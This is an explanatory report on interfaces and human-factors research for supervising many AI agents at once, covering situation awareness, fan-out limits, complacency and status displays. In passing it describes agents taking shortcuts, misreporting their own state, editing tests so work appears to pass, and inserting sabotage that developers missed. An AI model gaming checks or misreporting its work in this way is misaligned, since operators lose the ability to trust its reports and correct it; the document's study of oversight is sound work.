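# Interfaces for supervising many AI agents without reading everything they produce

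## What the operator of many AI agents has to know

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little instruction along the way. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent told to fix a bug opens files, runs the program, reads the error, changes the code and runs it again, and may continue for minutes or hours before it reports back. People increasingly run several agents at once. The operator, the person responsible for supervising them, then has to find out what all of them are doing and which one has gone wrong. Supervision interfaces help by providing status screens, alerts, summaries, and links to the underlying records.

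The engineering name for such equipment, "human-system interface", comes from nuclear control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 guidelines still referred to the control room in their title, *Guidelines for Control Room Design Reviews*. The newer term appears in the title of a 1994 report for the commission by O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, *Advanced Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline*. The commission then adopted the term for its own revised guidelines, which it announced in *NUREG-0700, Rev. 1; Issuance, Availability* (1996). Revision 4 of the commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* still uses the term for whatever connects plant personnel with the plant's systems.

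More data exists on software developers than on any other group that supervises AI agents today. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, sampled one week of GitHub Copilot use in June 2026 and counted 3.2 million users and about 13 million agent sessions. Agents started 87% of the calls to the language model, and a tenth of the sessions ran past 100 such calls. It is less certain how many sessions one developer runs at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers and researchers at one organisation, all experienced in running agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three sessions, and one had spread small tasks across 20. Scientists also supervise agents, and engineers have proposed doing so in power plants.

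### Agents, traces and supervisory control

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, break an agent's work into stages. The user states a goal, a language model interprets it and turns it into a plan, and a layer of software tools carries out the plan. One agent's work on one task, from start to finish, is a run. It produces an output and a trace, which is the full record of what the agent read, reasoned, did and produced. Passi and Singh point out that the user hands over discretion along with the action, because the agent chooses the procedure. In the computational biology lab where they did fieldwork, some agents appeared to finish a scientific task, and only a closer look showed that the result came from a shortcut or from misaligned data.

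So the output alone is poor evidence, and the trace matters. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the trace includes the agent's reasoning in plain language, its plans, the tools it selects, the arguments it passes to them, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces. The trace is hard to work with because it is dense and arrives fast, and parts of it can change or disappear. The reasoning also does not always reflect what drove the agent's actions.

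Supervising AI agents is a form of what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while machines act. Engineers knew this arrangement decades before language models. The engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to develop the idea, and the workshop report he edited with Robert Hennessy, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), explains the name by analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directives, and staff members translate them into detailed actions, then condense the detailed results into a summary for the supervisor. A computer can do both of the staff's jobs.

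The report gives a strict and a broad definition. Under the strict definition, the computer closes a control loop by sensing, acting, sensing the result and acting again, with only blanket authorisation from the person. A coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests and edits again fits this definition well. The broad definition also includes a computer that only transforms data into an integrated picture, or turns commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback. Agents that only advise fit the broad definition. An operator may be unable to tell which kind is at work because everything passes through the same computer.

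A supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience for the next plan. Sheridan's later short statement, *Automation*, adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. With agents, diagnosis is much of the supervisor's work, because noticing that an agent has stopped is far easier than working out why.

Developers seem to have arrived at nearly the same cycle on their own. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from a single company. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it in real time and reviewing the result afterwards. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

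### A plant with twelve agents

The following case is invented but based on a published proposal. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a group of advisory agents that would assist a nuclear control room. One tracks alarms, another looks up procedures, and another summarises what the human operators say to each other. The agents can read plant data but cannot operate anything. The paper is a design argument and reports no experiment.

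In the invented plant, a shift supervisor has twelve such agents. At 13:20 agent 7 queries the plant data and finds pump B available. At 13:35 a maintenance crew takes pump B out of service, and agent 3, which follows the maintenance records, notes the change. Agent 7 does not check the pump again. By 14:10 it has completed a plan to switch cooling to pump B at 15:00 and is waiting for the supervisor's approval.

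Agent 7 is relying on stale information, which was true when the agent read it but may no longer be. Hildebrandt explains that agents are prone to this because each one works from a snapshot of the situation, put together when the software calls it, and cannot perceive a new alarm or a human decision while generating its answer. Two agents in the same room can therefore have different pictures of the plant, each coherent on its own. In Hildebrandt's own example, which is close to the invented one, a discussion of procedures assumes that a pump is available after a discussion of alarms has established that it isn't.

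### Three levels of situation awareness

The supervisor at 14:10 needs what is technically called situation awareness. The study of it grew mainly out of aviation accident investigations, according to *Situational Awareness*, an overview page from the engineering society IEEE. The standard account, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995), distinguishes three levels.

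The first level is perception, or noticing the relevant elements of the situation. In this case, the person notices that agent 7 is waiting for approval and that its plan uses pump B. The second level is comprehension, or understanding what those elements mean together. The person understands that the plan relies on a reading from 13:20 and that the crew isolated the pump after that. The third level is projection, or foreseeing what comes next. The person foresees that, unless something changes, the plan will fail within the hour when somebody tries to start a pump that cannot run.

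Each level depends on the one below it, and a screen can support the first perfectly but fail to support the second. The supervisor has to follow both the state of the agents and the state of the world they are working on, and status displays mostly cover the agents. For example, a supervisor who approves a plan because a tile accurately reads "agent 7: plan complete, awaiting approval" can still be wrong about the state of the plant.

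Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on building awareness. Supervising twelve agents strains both, and no matter how good the interface is, there is some number of agents beyond which one person can no longer follow them all.

### Why reading everything fails

An operator cannot keep up with many agents by reading their traces. Long and colleagues compare coding agents, which generate 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, with adults, who read about 5.3. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Twelve agents writing at 40 tokens a second would produce 480 tokens a second, roughly 90 times what one person can read.

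The writing speeds come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. They are the medians for Claude Code (46.8) and Codex (33.9), not the ends of a range. The overall median is about 40.7, so 40 is a fair round number, but it applies only while the model is generating. Generation took 41% of the time between a developer's request and the final answer. For most of the rest, the agent was waiting for tools, such as a test run or a build.

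The reading speed comes from Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average, which is 238 ÷ 0.75 ÷ 60, or about 5.3 tokens a second. For twelve busy agents the ratio becomes:

12 × 40 × 0.41 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 37

The totals in the TraceLab data show that a ratio near 40 is a better estimate than 90. They include 186.9 million output tokens over 2,783 hours of response time, which works out to 18.7 tokens a second per working agent and a ratio of about 42.

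Other corrections would lower or raise the ratio. The token counts include reasoning that nobody outside the AI company can read, because both products encrypt it in their logs. For Codex it makes up about two fifths of the output, and removing the same share for all twelve agents would bring the ratio down to the low twenties. But a trace also contains what the agent read, and agent 7's mistake is in that part. Zhu and colleagues report that some 19% of the freshly processed input was new to the agents, which comes to about 440 million tokens, more than twice the output. Counting that material brings the ratio back to around a hundred. The reading speed is also generous, since it comes from ordinary prose and traces are full of code and log lines.

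All of this assumes that the twelve agents are busy. In the TraceLab sessions, agents spent 92% of the elapsed time waiting for the human, largely because developers left sessions open for hours or days. An operator can always reduce the output to a readable amount by leaving agents idle, but then less work gets done.

Reading one hour of output from twelve busy agents would take a working figure of 37 hours. An operator who did nothing but read all day would see less than 3% of the output, so what they know would depend almost entirely on which part they read.

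### The parts of the interface

Sheridan and Hennessy drew the same conclusion for industrial plants. A supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of every event in it, and might be unable to take in all the relevant facts even with access to them. Ideally, they wrote, the system would provide only the information a decision requires, present it as clearly as possible, alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and suggest actions or lay out their likely results.

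Interfaces for AI agents divide this work among several parts, which an operator typically sees in order of increasing detail. An overview display shows the current state of all agents. Flags signal that a particular agent or run may need attention. A summary condenses one or more traces; a model writes it, or a program fills it in from logs. A briefing combines summaries and flags for one role or one moment, such as a shift change; a coordinator agent often prepares it from the other agents' reports. Links lead from any of these statements back to the trace, and random checks send the operator to unflagged runs.

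The last two are included because, as Sheridan and Hennessy noted in discussing trust, a supervisor has to judge how well the system performs and, separately, how far to believe its reports on its own performance. Unlike a faulty pressure gauge, an agent can give a wrong report in plausible prose. The coordinator that condenses these reports for the supervisor is usually another language model working from its own snapshot. If the coordinator in the invented plant read agent 7's plan but missed agent 3's note, its briefing would read smoothly but name the wrong pump.

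### Measuring awareness and workload

Whether these parts work is a question for experiments, and three measures recur in them.

SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, tests what a person knows during a simulated task. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels of situation awareness, then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. The supervisor might be asked which agents are waiting, which plans rest on outdated readings, and what will happen at 15:00.

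SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to rate, usually after the task, how much attention the situation demanded (D), how much they had available (S, for supply) and how well they understood the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S).

NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, is a self-rating of workload and does not measure awareness. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the ratings, with or without weighting each scale by how much it mattered in the task.

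A disagreement between SAGAT and SART can reveal that a supervisor understands less than they think. A supervisor who has just approved agent 7's plan from a tidy screen would probably report good understanding and plenty of spare attention, giving a high SART score, but then get the SAGAT question about pump B wrong. Their reported workload would also be low, because approving a plan takes less effort than checking it. Long and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they tested their overview tool. Developers finished more work and reported less effort in keeping track, but their sense of control did not improve significantly, and the study did not measure how accurately they checked the agents' code.

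## How many agents one person can follow, and what load does to awareness

About twenty years before developers began running coding agents side by side, robotics researchers were asking how many machines one person can supervise. They estimated the number from how long a machine can work unattended and how long a person needs to set it going again. This estimate, called fan-out, is an upper limit. People usually manage fewer machines, often because they don't notice that one needs help.

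### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the attention that a single robot demands. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a level the operator accepts. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the performance back up, and most of it goes on thinking rather than typing. One cycle consists of both, but the robot occupies the operator only during the second. The fraction of the operator's time that it takes is therefore:

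interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes a tenth of the operator's time, the operator can handle ten. The number of robots is the same fraction turned upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect period. If each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of the operator's time, the operator can attend to ten other agents while one works, which makes 11 in all. Longer periods of working alone do not necessarily raise this number. If an agent works for 40 minutes but leaves twice as much to check, so each interaction takes 4 minutes, the total is still 11.

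For a team of different robots, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. One demanding robot can make the team unmanageable. If one of the 11 agents can be left alone for only 5 minutes, but the other ten need 20 minutes of attention in total, the operator cannot keep up.

Neglect time depends on the task and the operator as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich's example is a simple robot that accepts a compass direction and drives until it meets a tree or a rock, much as a coding agent works until it finishes, fails or needs input. More obstacles shorten the neglect time. Distrust does too, because a doubtful operator steps in before the robot needs help. Slowing the robot down lengthens the neglect time but gets no more work done. Fuller instructions can also lengthen it, though they may take more time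 to write than they save.

A robot can also appear to be doing well when it is not. Olsen and Goodrich describe one that approaches its target quickly but is heading into a dead end. Agent 7 in the invented plant had the same problem once pump B was out of service, and an operator who judged its neglect time by its progress would have been 35 minutes late.

### Waiting for help

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. A machine may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They added both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

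fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example above, 3 minutes of waiting per cycle cut the number of agents from 11 to 5:

20 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 5

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. A wait counted as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the person was not working on anything else. Unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for dealing with the problem. They made up 63% of the total in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

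Including the measured waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of decision support. The smallest drop, 36%, was for the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. This saved a lot of handling, but the person still had to notice when a plan needed changing.

The people who struggled most used a version meant to help them plan ahead. It highlighted busy periods in the coming minutes and recommended ways to relieve them. People became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention at that moment. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak, but unnoticed problems caused the most delay in both the easier and the harder sessions.

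The revised formula wrongly counts the time an agent spends waiting to be noticed as time the operator spends on it. In the example, five agents that each need 2 minutes in a 25-minute cycle keep the operator busy only 40% of the time. The operator could take on a sixth and let all six stand idle now and then. The limit of 5 therefore makes most sense where a neglected machine does harm, as when a drone flies into a threat area. Where waiting only wastes an agent's time, people can reasonably run more.

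Coding agents seem to be mostly the harmless kind. Developers already leave them idle most of the time, although it is unclear from session logs how much of that waiting the developers know about.

### When several agents need help at once

Eleven agents that each need 2 minutes in a 22-minute cycle fill the operator's time completely. The arrangement works only if each agent asks for help just as the operator finishes with the one before. Real requests are less orderly. Queueing theory has a standard model for one repairer looking after several machines that break down at random. With working times averaging 20 minutes and repairs averaging 2, both varying randomly (following an exponential distribution), the model gives these results:

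| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.4 minutes |
| 5 | 44% | 0.9 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is eight agents, before allowing for requests the operator fails to notice.

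The table still assumes that the agents need help independently of one another. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if they cannot do each other's jobs and the performance of one does not depend on that of another. AI agents are often not independent in this sense. Several may use the same model, code and login, so that a single fault stops them all. If 11 agents stop at the same moment and each needs 2 minutes, the last one waits 20 minutes and the average wait is 10. In a control room, an alarm from the plant can cause the same problem by giving many agents something new to report just when the operator has other urgent work.

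Dependence can also make supervision easier. Crandall and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with the performance of people managing robot teams, and most of the predictions were close. But in complicated environments with simple robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They stationed the robots in different regions, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest, which worked because any robot could collect any target. The formula still ranked the different kinds of team in almost the right order, which suggests it is better for comparing designs than for predicting exact numbers.

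Of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 divided up code or tasks so that their agents would not touch each other's output. One found that when sessions overlapped in the same code repository, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

### How many agents people supervise in practice

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending largely on how much the vehicles could do by themselves. The numbers from actual use vary far more.

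**Coding agents.** Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four sessions at once, usually three. Apart from the outlier with 20, nobody had run more than eight. A developer who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which suggests this person had little attention left for more. Under the revised formula, a limit of three means an agent works alone for about twice as long as it spends waiting for and receiving help, for example 10 minutes compared with 5.

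However, developers may stop at three for reasons other than attention. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a task can run out of useful work for more robots before the operator runs out of attention, and a software project may contain only three tasks that can be done at the same time. But even with three agents, developers showed signs of strain. They reported that they were most likely to miss questions and errors, the two events that needed an immediate response, and that they would turn to a session and find it stuck. Cummings and Mitchell measured this kind of unnoticed waiting with drones.

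**Robot swarms.** The highest figure comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that tested swarms of ground robots and drones in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the final exercise in November 2021. The swarm had more than 100 vehicles, according to Oregon State University's account of the study.

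A commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the vehicles on a three-dimensional model of the town. Sensors recorded signs of mental, vocal, auditory and physical effort, and a model estimated visual effort. An algorithm combined these into 12,181 usable estimates of overall workload, of which 3.2% fell in the overload range. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently but still completed their missions.

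The commanders gave orders such as "survey this building", and software picked nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. Vehicles with the same order appeared as a group, so the commanders did not follow 100 separate machines. One picture in the paper shows six such groups at the start of a mission. The team also prepared and simulated its mission plans beforehand. Drones could swap places when a battery ran low, and a drone that the mock enemy had disabled flew back and landed by itself.

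In fan-out terms, grouping cuts the interaction time per vehicle to a small fraction, and a safe default behaviour means little is lost while a vehicle waits. The same methods would help with many AI agents doing similar tasks, but less with agents that each have a different job. The study measured workload and mission success, but not how much the commanders knew about individual vehicles. The sample was two trained people using a system their own team had built.

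**Driverless cars.** In February 2026, the taxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant (*Advice, Not Control*, Waymo, 2026). The whole fleet is unlikely to be on the road at once, so the number of rides is a better guide. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours in that time, which comes to about 34 rides per hour for each assistant. An average ride can therefore take at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time.

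Such a ratio is possible because the cars drive themselves and the assistants only advise them in difficult situations. When a car requests advice, the assistants don't have to notice the problem themselves. But a car that misjudges a situation without detecting any difficulty would not request advice, and the ratio does not measure how often that happens.

Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven companies 14 questions, including how often people intervened, as part of an investigation into the industry's use of remote assistants. It found that safety practices varied widely and that companies disclosed little. The office argued that requirements should depend on how autonomous the vehicles are and be strictest for cars without a safety driver. In China, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three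 cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to the website Human Progress.

For advisory agents in a control room, the web page *Cognitive Load and Agent Supervision Limits* proposes that one operator can follow four to six in normal operation, and perhaps fewer than three during a disturbance. This is a designer's estimate based on two general theories, without data. One theory holds that people can keep about four independent items in working memory, but an agent is not necessarily one item. Keeping track of agent 7 meant remembering its plan, the age of its pump reading and the maintenance work, although a good display could show some of this so the operator doesn't have to remember it. The page notes that nobody has published a study of how performance changes as an operator gets more language-model agents. It also recommends running more agents during disturbances, even though it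 expects the operator to follow fewer then.

These figures do not give a single limit for AI agents. One operator can supervise many machines when they do similar work, fail safely and signal when they need help, but only a few agents when each has a different task and the operator must judge the quality of every result.

### Out of the loop

Automating more of the work raises fan-out because the machines need less help. But older research on automation found that people who watch a machine do a job tend to understand the situation less well than people who take part in it, and they are slower to take over when the machine fails. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

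*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applied rules to recommend a choice. The help ranged from none to full automation. At intermediate levels, either the program advised and the person decided, or the program decided unless the person objected. The expert system then failed, and participants had to continue without it.

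People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked manually. They could still report the basic facts about as well (Endsley's first level of situation awareness), but they understood less of what the facts meant (the second level). This loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still had a part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from actively working things out to passively receiving the results.

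The supervisor in the invented plant is in a similar situation, reading a finished plan. A supervisor who had drawn up the plan would probably have checked the pump, or at least remembered when it was last checked.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) reviewed 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each by how much of the work it took over, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation clearly improved performance while the machine worked and, less consistently, reduced workload. But it also reduced situation awareness, and it made performance worse when the machine failed.

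The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Coding agents go further, since they also carry out the actions they choose. The plant's advisory agents cannot operate anything, but they still choose actions when they submit a finished plan for approval. If the finding applies to them, a supervisor would stay more aware with an agent that reported "pump B was available at 13:20" and left the planning to people, but would also get less done.

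Researchers dispute whether the pattern holds among experts in realistic conditions. Many of the experiments used students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the expected trade-off among professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Experienced operators may know the plant well enough to compensate for what they did not follow. An operator whose agents are all working on unfamiliar material would not have that knowledge.

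### Complacency and loss of vigilance

Complacency, in this research, means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Both beginners and experts are susceptible, and practice alone does not eliminate it.

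*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. Participants were supposed to catch any fault the system missed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system caught far fewer of its misses than those with the alternating one. Other participants, who only had to watch the engine display, caught nearly all of the misses.

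When a person supervises many agents, each agent always competes with the others for attention, which is one of the two conditions that made complacency worse. If the agents are also steadily reliable, both conditions are present. The person then directs attention to where it is usually useful, which makes sense until an agent that has been right fifty times is wrong. Telling operators to be more careful would not help much, because they would have to take the extra attention from something else.

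People lose vigilance even when they have only one thing to watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and report its rare double steps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Few operators of AI agents face anything so monotonous, but a supervisor on a quiet night shift might come close.

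Both too much work and too little can reduce an operator's awareness. Cummings and Mitchell make this point in explaining why unnoticed waits are hard to predict. An operator may miss a problem while busy with something else, or because boredom has let their attention lapse.

### Load without extra machines

Load depends on more than the number of machines. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch one simulated vehicle at a time, either a self-driving car or a drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants then reported how many vehicles had closed in, from where and in what order, and rated their awareness and workload. Threats could come from eight positions on one level for the car and from 14 positions at three heights for the drone.

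With an ordinary screen display, average self-rated awareness (SART) fell from 21.3 with the car to 16.0 with the drone, and the workload rating rose from 4.7 to 5.4. Awareness fell because people gave the drone somewhat more attention but the task's demands rose even more, and they felt they understood less. An operator might therefore find one complicated agent as tiring as several simple ones.

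The study also tested a vest that vibrated to signal the direction of each approaching vehicle. With the vest on and the screens off, people rated their awareness of the drone's situation at 21.5, well above the 16.0 they gave with the screens alone. Their workload rating hardly changed. The vest may have improved their awareness, since it pointed directly to the vehicles they had to report. But Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings, not the accuracy of the reports, so participants may only have felt better informed. The car and drone tasks also differed in several other ways, including how the vest encoded direction.

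In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested a software assistant meant to reduce the operator's load. Ten certified drone pilots each managed four simulated drones over a wildfire, with and without the assistant, which estimated the risk to the mission and recommended responses. It made no significant difference to performance, workload, awareness or trust. Average self-rated awareness was 27.3 with the assistant and 27.4 without it, on a scale with a maximum of 46.

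The pilots reported low workload in both cases, so there may have been little for the assistant to relieve. With only ten pilots, only a large effect would have been visible. Differences between the pilots were much larger than any effect of the software, with individual awareness scores ranging from 15 to 41. If people differ this much with four drones, a single recommended number of agents per operator will be too high for some and too low for others.

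In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) had people without special training monitor either three or six simulated robots. In both cases a robot began to stray from its route every five seconds, so the larger group added places to look without adding errors. Even so, the difficulty of the task influenced how willing people were to let the robots act on their own. Heavy load may change what operators allow the machines to do, as well as how closely they watch them.

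### What researchers have repeated with AI agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from older automation, such as expert systems, simulated engine monitors and robots following routes. Those systems did narrow jobs and usually failed in recognisable ways, whereas language-model agents work on open-ended tasks and explain themselves in fluent prose. Good explanations might keep operators more involved than a silent autopilot could, but they might also make it easier to accept a wrong result.

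Interviews confirm that developers with several agents overlook questions and errors, as the formula with waiting time predicts. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents and 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. Two thirds of these failures occurred mainly because the developers had barely reviewed the code, and 11% because routine use had made them trust the agents too much.

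That result fits the research on complacency, but it does not test the central claim that people check less when they have more to do. To test that properly, researchers would give similar groups of people one, three, six or twelve agents each, plant the same errors in the agents' work, and compare how many each group catches. They would also need to ask participants what they know about the agents, since people can finish more tasks while understanding less.

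*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices that militaries might apply to AI agents. It warns that opaque, changing agents that delegate work to each other erode the operator's understanding and leave less time to intervene. But it does not assess how well anyone can supervise such agents, because that requires experiments with people, and the practices it collected included none.

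## Overview displays that show the state of every agent

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone study, the longest delays came from problems nobody had noticed. An overview display should shorten those delays. Of the 14 developers that Long and colleagues interviewed, ten had made a rough version by arranging their windows so that every session was visible at a glance, and some watched for a busy agent's moving icon to stop. But a stopped icon can mean that the agent has finished, asked a question or crashed, and the developer has to open the window to find out which.

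### From log to screen

A purpose-built display gets its information from logs. The software around an agent records an event whenever the agent calls a tool, gets a result, changes a file or asks a question, and stamps each event with the time and the agent's name. In Long and colleagues' tool, ParallelPilot, a background program checks the agents' stored conversations every two seconds, and the dashboard refreshes about every two and a half seconds. A new event can therefore take up to about five seconds to reach the screen, plus the time a model needs to summarise it.

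The display then assigns each agent a state. Five states cover most situations:

| State | What the log contains | What the operator may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Recent events and no open question | Nothing |
| Waiting for input | A question or approval request without a reply | Answer it |
| Blocked | An error, a missing permission or a missing result from another agent | Remove the obstacle |
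| Finished | A report that the task is complete | Check the result |
| Silent | No events for longer than this kind of step usually takes | Find out why |

An agent can fit two of these descriptions at once, so the order of the rules matters. If an agent asked a question at 13:00 and has logged nothing since, it is both waiting and silent. A program that tests for silence first would label it silent, and the operator would look for a crash when the agent only needs an answer.

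A "silent" agent is one whose log has no new entries. The agent may have crashed or may be running a long test, or the logging may have failed. Engineers often add a heartbeat, a signal that the software sends every few seconds even when there is nothing new to log. If the heartbeat continues, the program is at least running. The time limit for silence has to depend on the step. Developers told Long and colleagues that they would look into a deployment that normally took two or three minutes if it was still going after ten.

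Simpler sets of states lose useful distinctions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes typical dashboards for agents in regular use as showing whether each agent is running, idle or failed, its current task and step, and the queue of pending work. "Idle" could mean that an agent has nothing to do or has been waiting 20 minutes for an answer, and the operator needs to respond only in the second case.

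### Reported and observed states

A display can take an agent's state from the agent's own report or from an independent observation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed the danger of confusing the two. A relief valve opened when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but it failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close.

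The operators relied on the lamp and believed the valve was closed, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. They did not heed other indications that it was open, and the leak continued for more than two hours. They also cut back the emergency water supply because they worried that the system was filling up. Much of the reactor core went without water for long periods and was severely damaged.

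The plant had installed the lamp as a safety measure after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The commission also blamed poor training and inadequate procedures, so a better lamp might not have prevented the accident. But the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute for one.

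When a display shows whether tests pass, the result returned by the test program is better evidence than the agent's statement that they do. Similarly, a mail server's record is better evidence that an email went out than the agent's report of sending it. Even a result from the test program does not prove that the bug is gone, especially if the agent was able to edit the tests, so a label such as "42 tests passed at 14:02" is safer than "bug fixed".

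Agents' own reports are still useful because some things are hard to observe from outside. An agent that keeps trying the same failed approach looks busy in the log, but it may be able to report that it is making no progress. It can also report that it was unsure what the user meant. A good display would show both the agent's reports and what was observed from outside, and highlight any conflict between them, such as "agent reports complete, last test run failed".

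In ParallelPilot, a language model infers each agent's state from its raw logs. If the model finds a long period of inactivity, an error or a question, the agent's card blinks yellow and shows a one-line explanation. If the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result. The task moves to the "Done" column only after the developer confirms it, so "Done" means that a person has accepted the work, though not necessarily that they checked it carefully. Using a model is convenient when agents write their logs in different ways, but the model can misread them. A fixed rule is more reliable when the software already labels questions in the logs.

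In a control room, operators also need to tell agents' statements apart from instrument readings. *HSI Architecture*, a design page for advisory agents in control rooms, requires a separate area, a distinct style and a clear label for everything the agents produce, because operators may otherwise unconsciously give an agent's recommendation the same authority as an instrument reading.

### What to show for each agent

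An operator needs at least five pieces of information about each agent. For agent 7 in the invented plant, they would be:

| Field | Agent 7 at 14:10 |
|---|---|
| Task | Plan the switch of cooling to pump B |
| State | Waiting for approval |
| Last update | 14:10 |
| Age of its data | Pump B last checked at 13:20, 50 minutes ago |
| Pending decision | Approve or reject the plan before 15:00 |

Displays often leave out the age of the data. The status panel proposed in *HSI Architecture* shows which agents are running, what each is focusing on, when it last updated and whether it has an error. Agent 7 would look healthy on this panel because it has just finished its plan. The update time shows when the agent last did something, which can be much later than when it last checked the facts. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island caused a similar problem. It ran hours behind events, so newly printed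 alarms described an old situation.

Finding the age of the data is harder than finding the time of the last event, because the program has to identify which readings the plan depends on. A simple program would list the equipment or files that the plan names and look up when the agent last read each one. A single age limit would not suit all data, because a written procedure may stay the same for a year, while a pump can go out of service in minutes.

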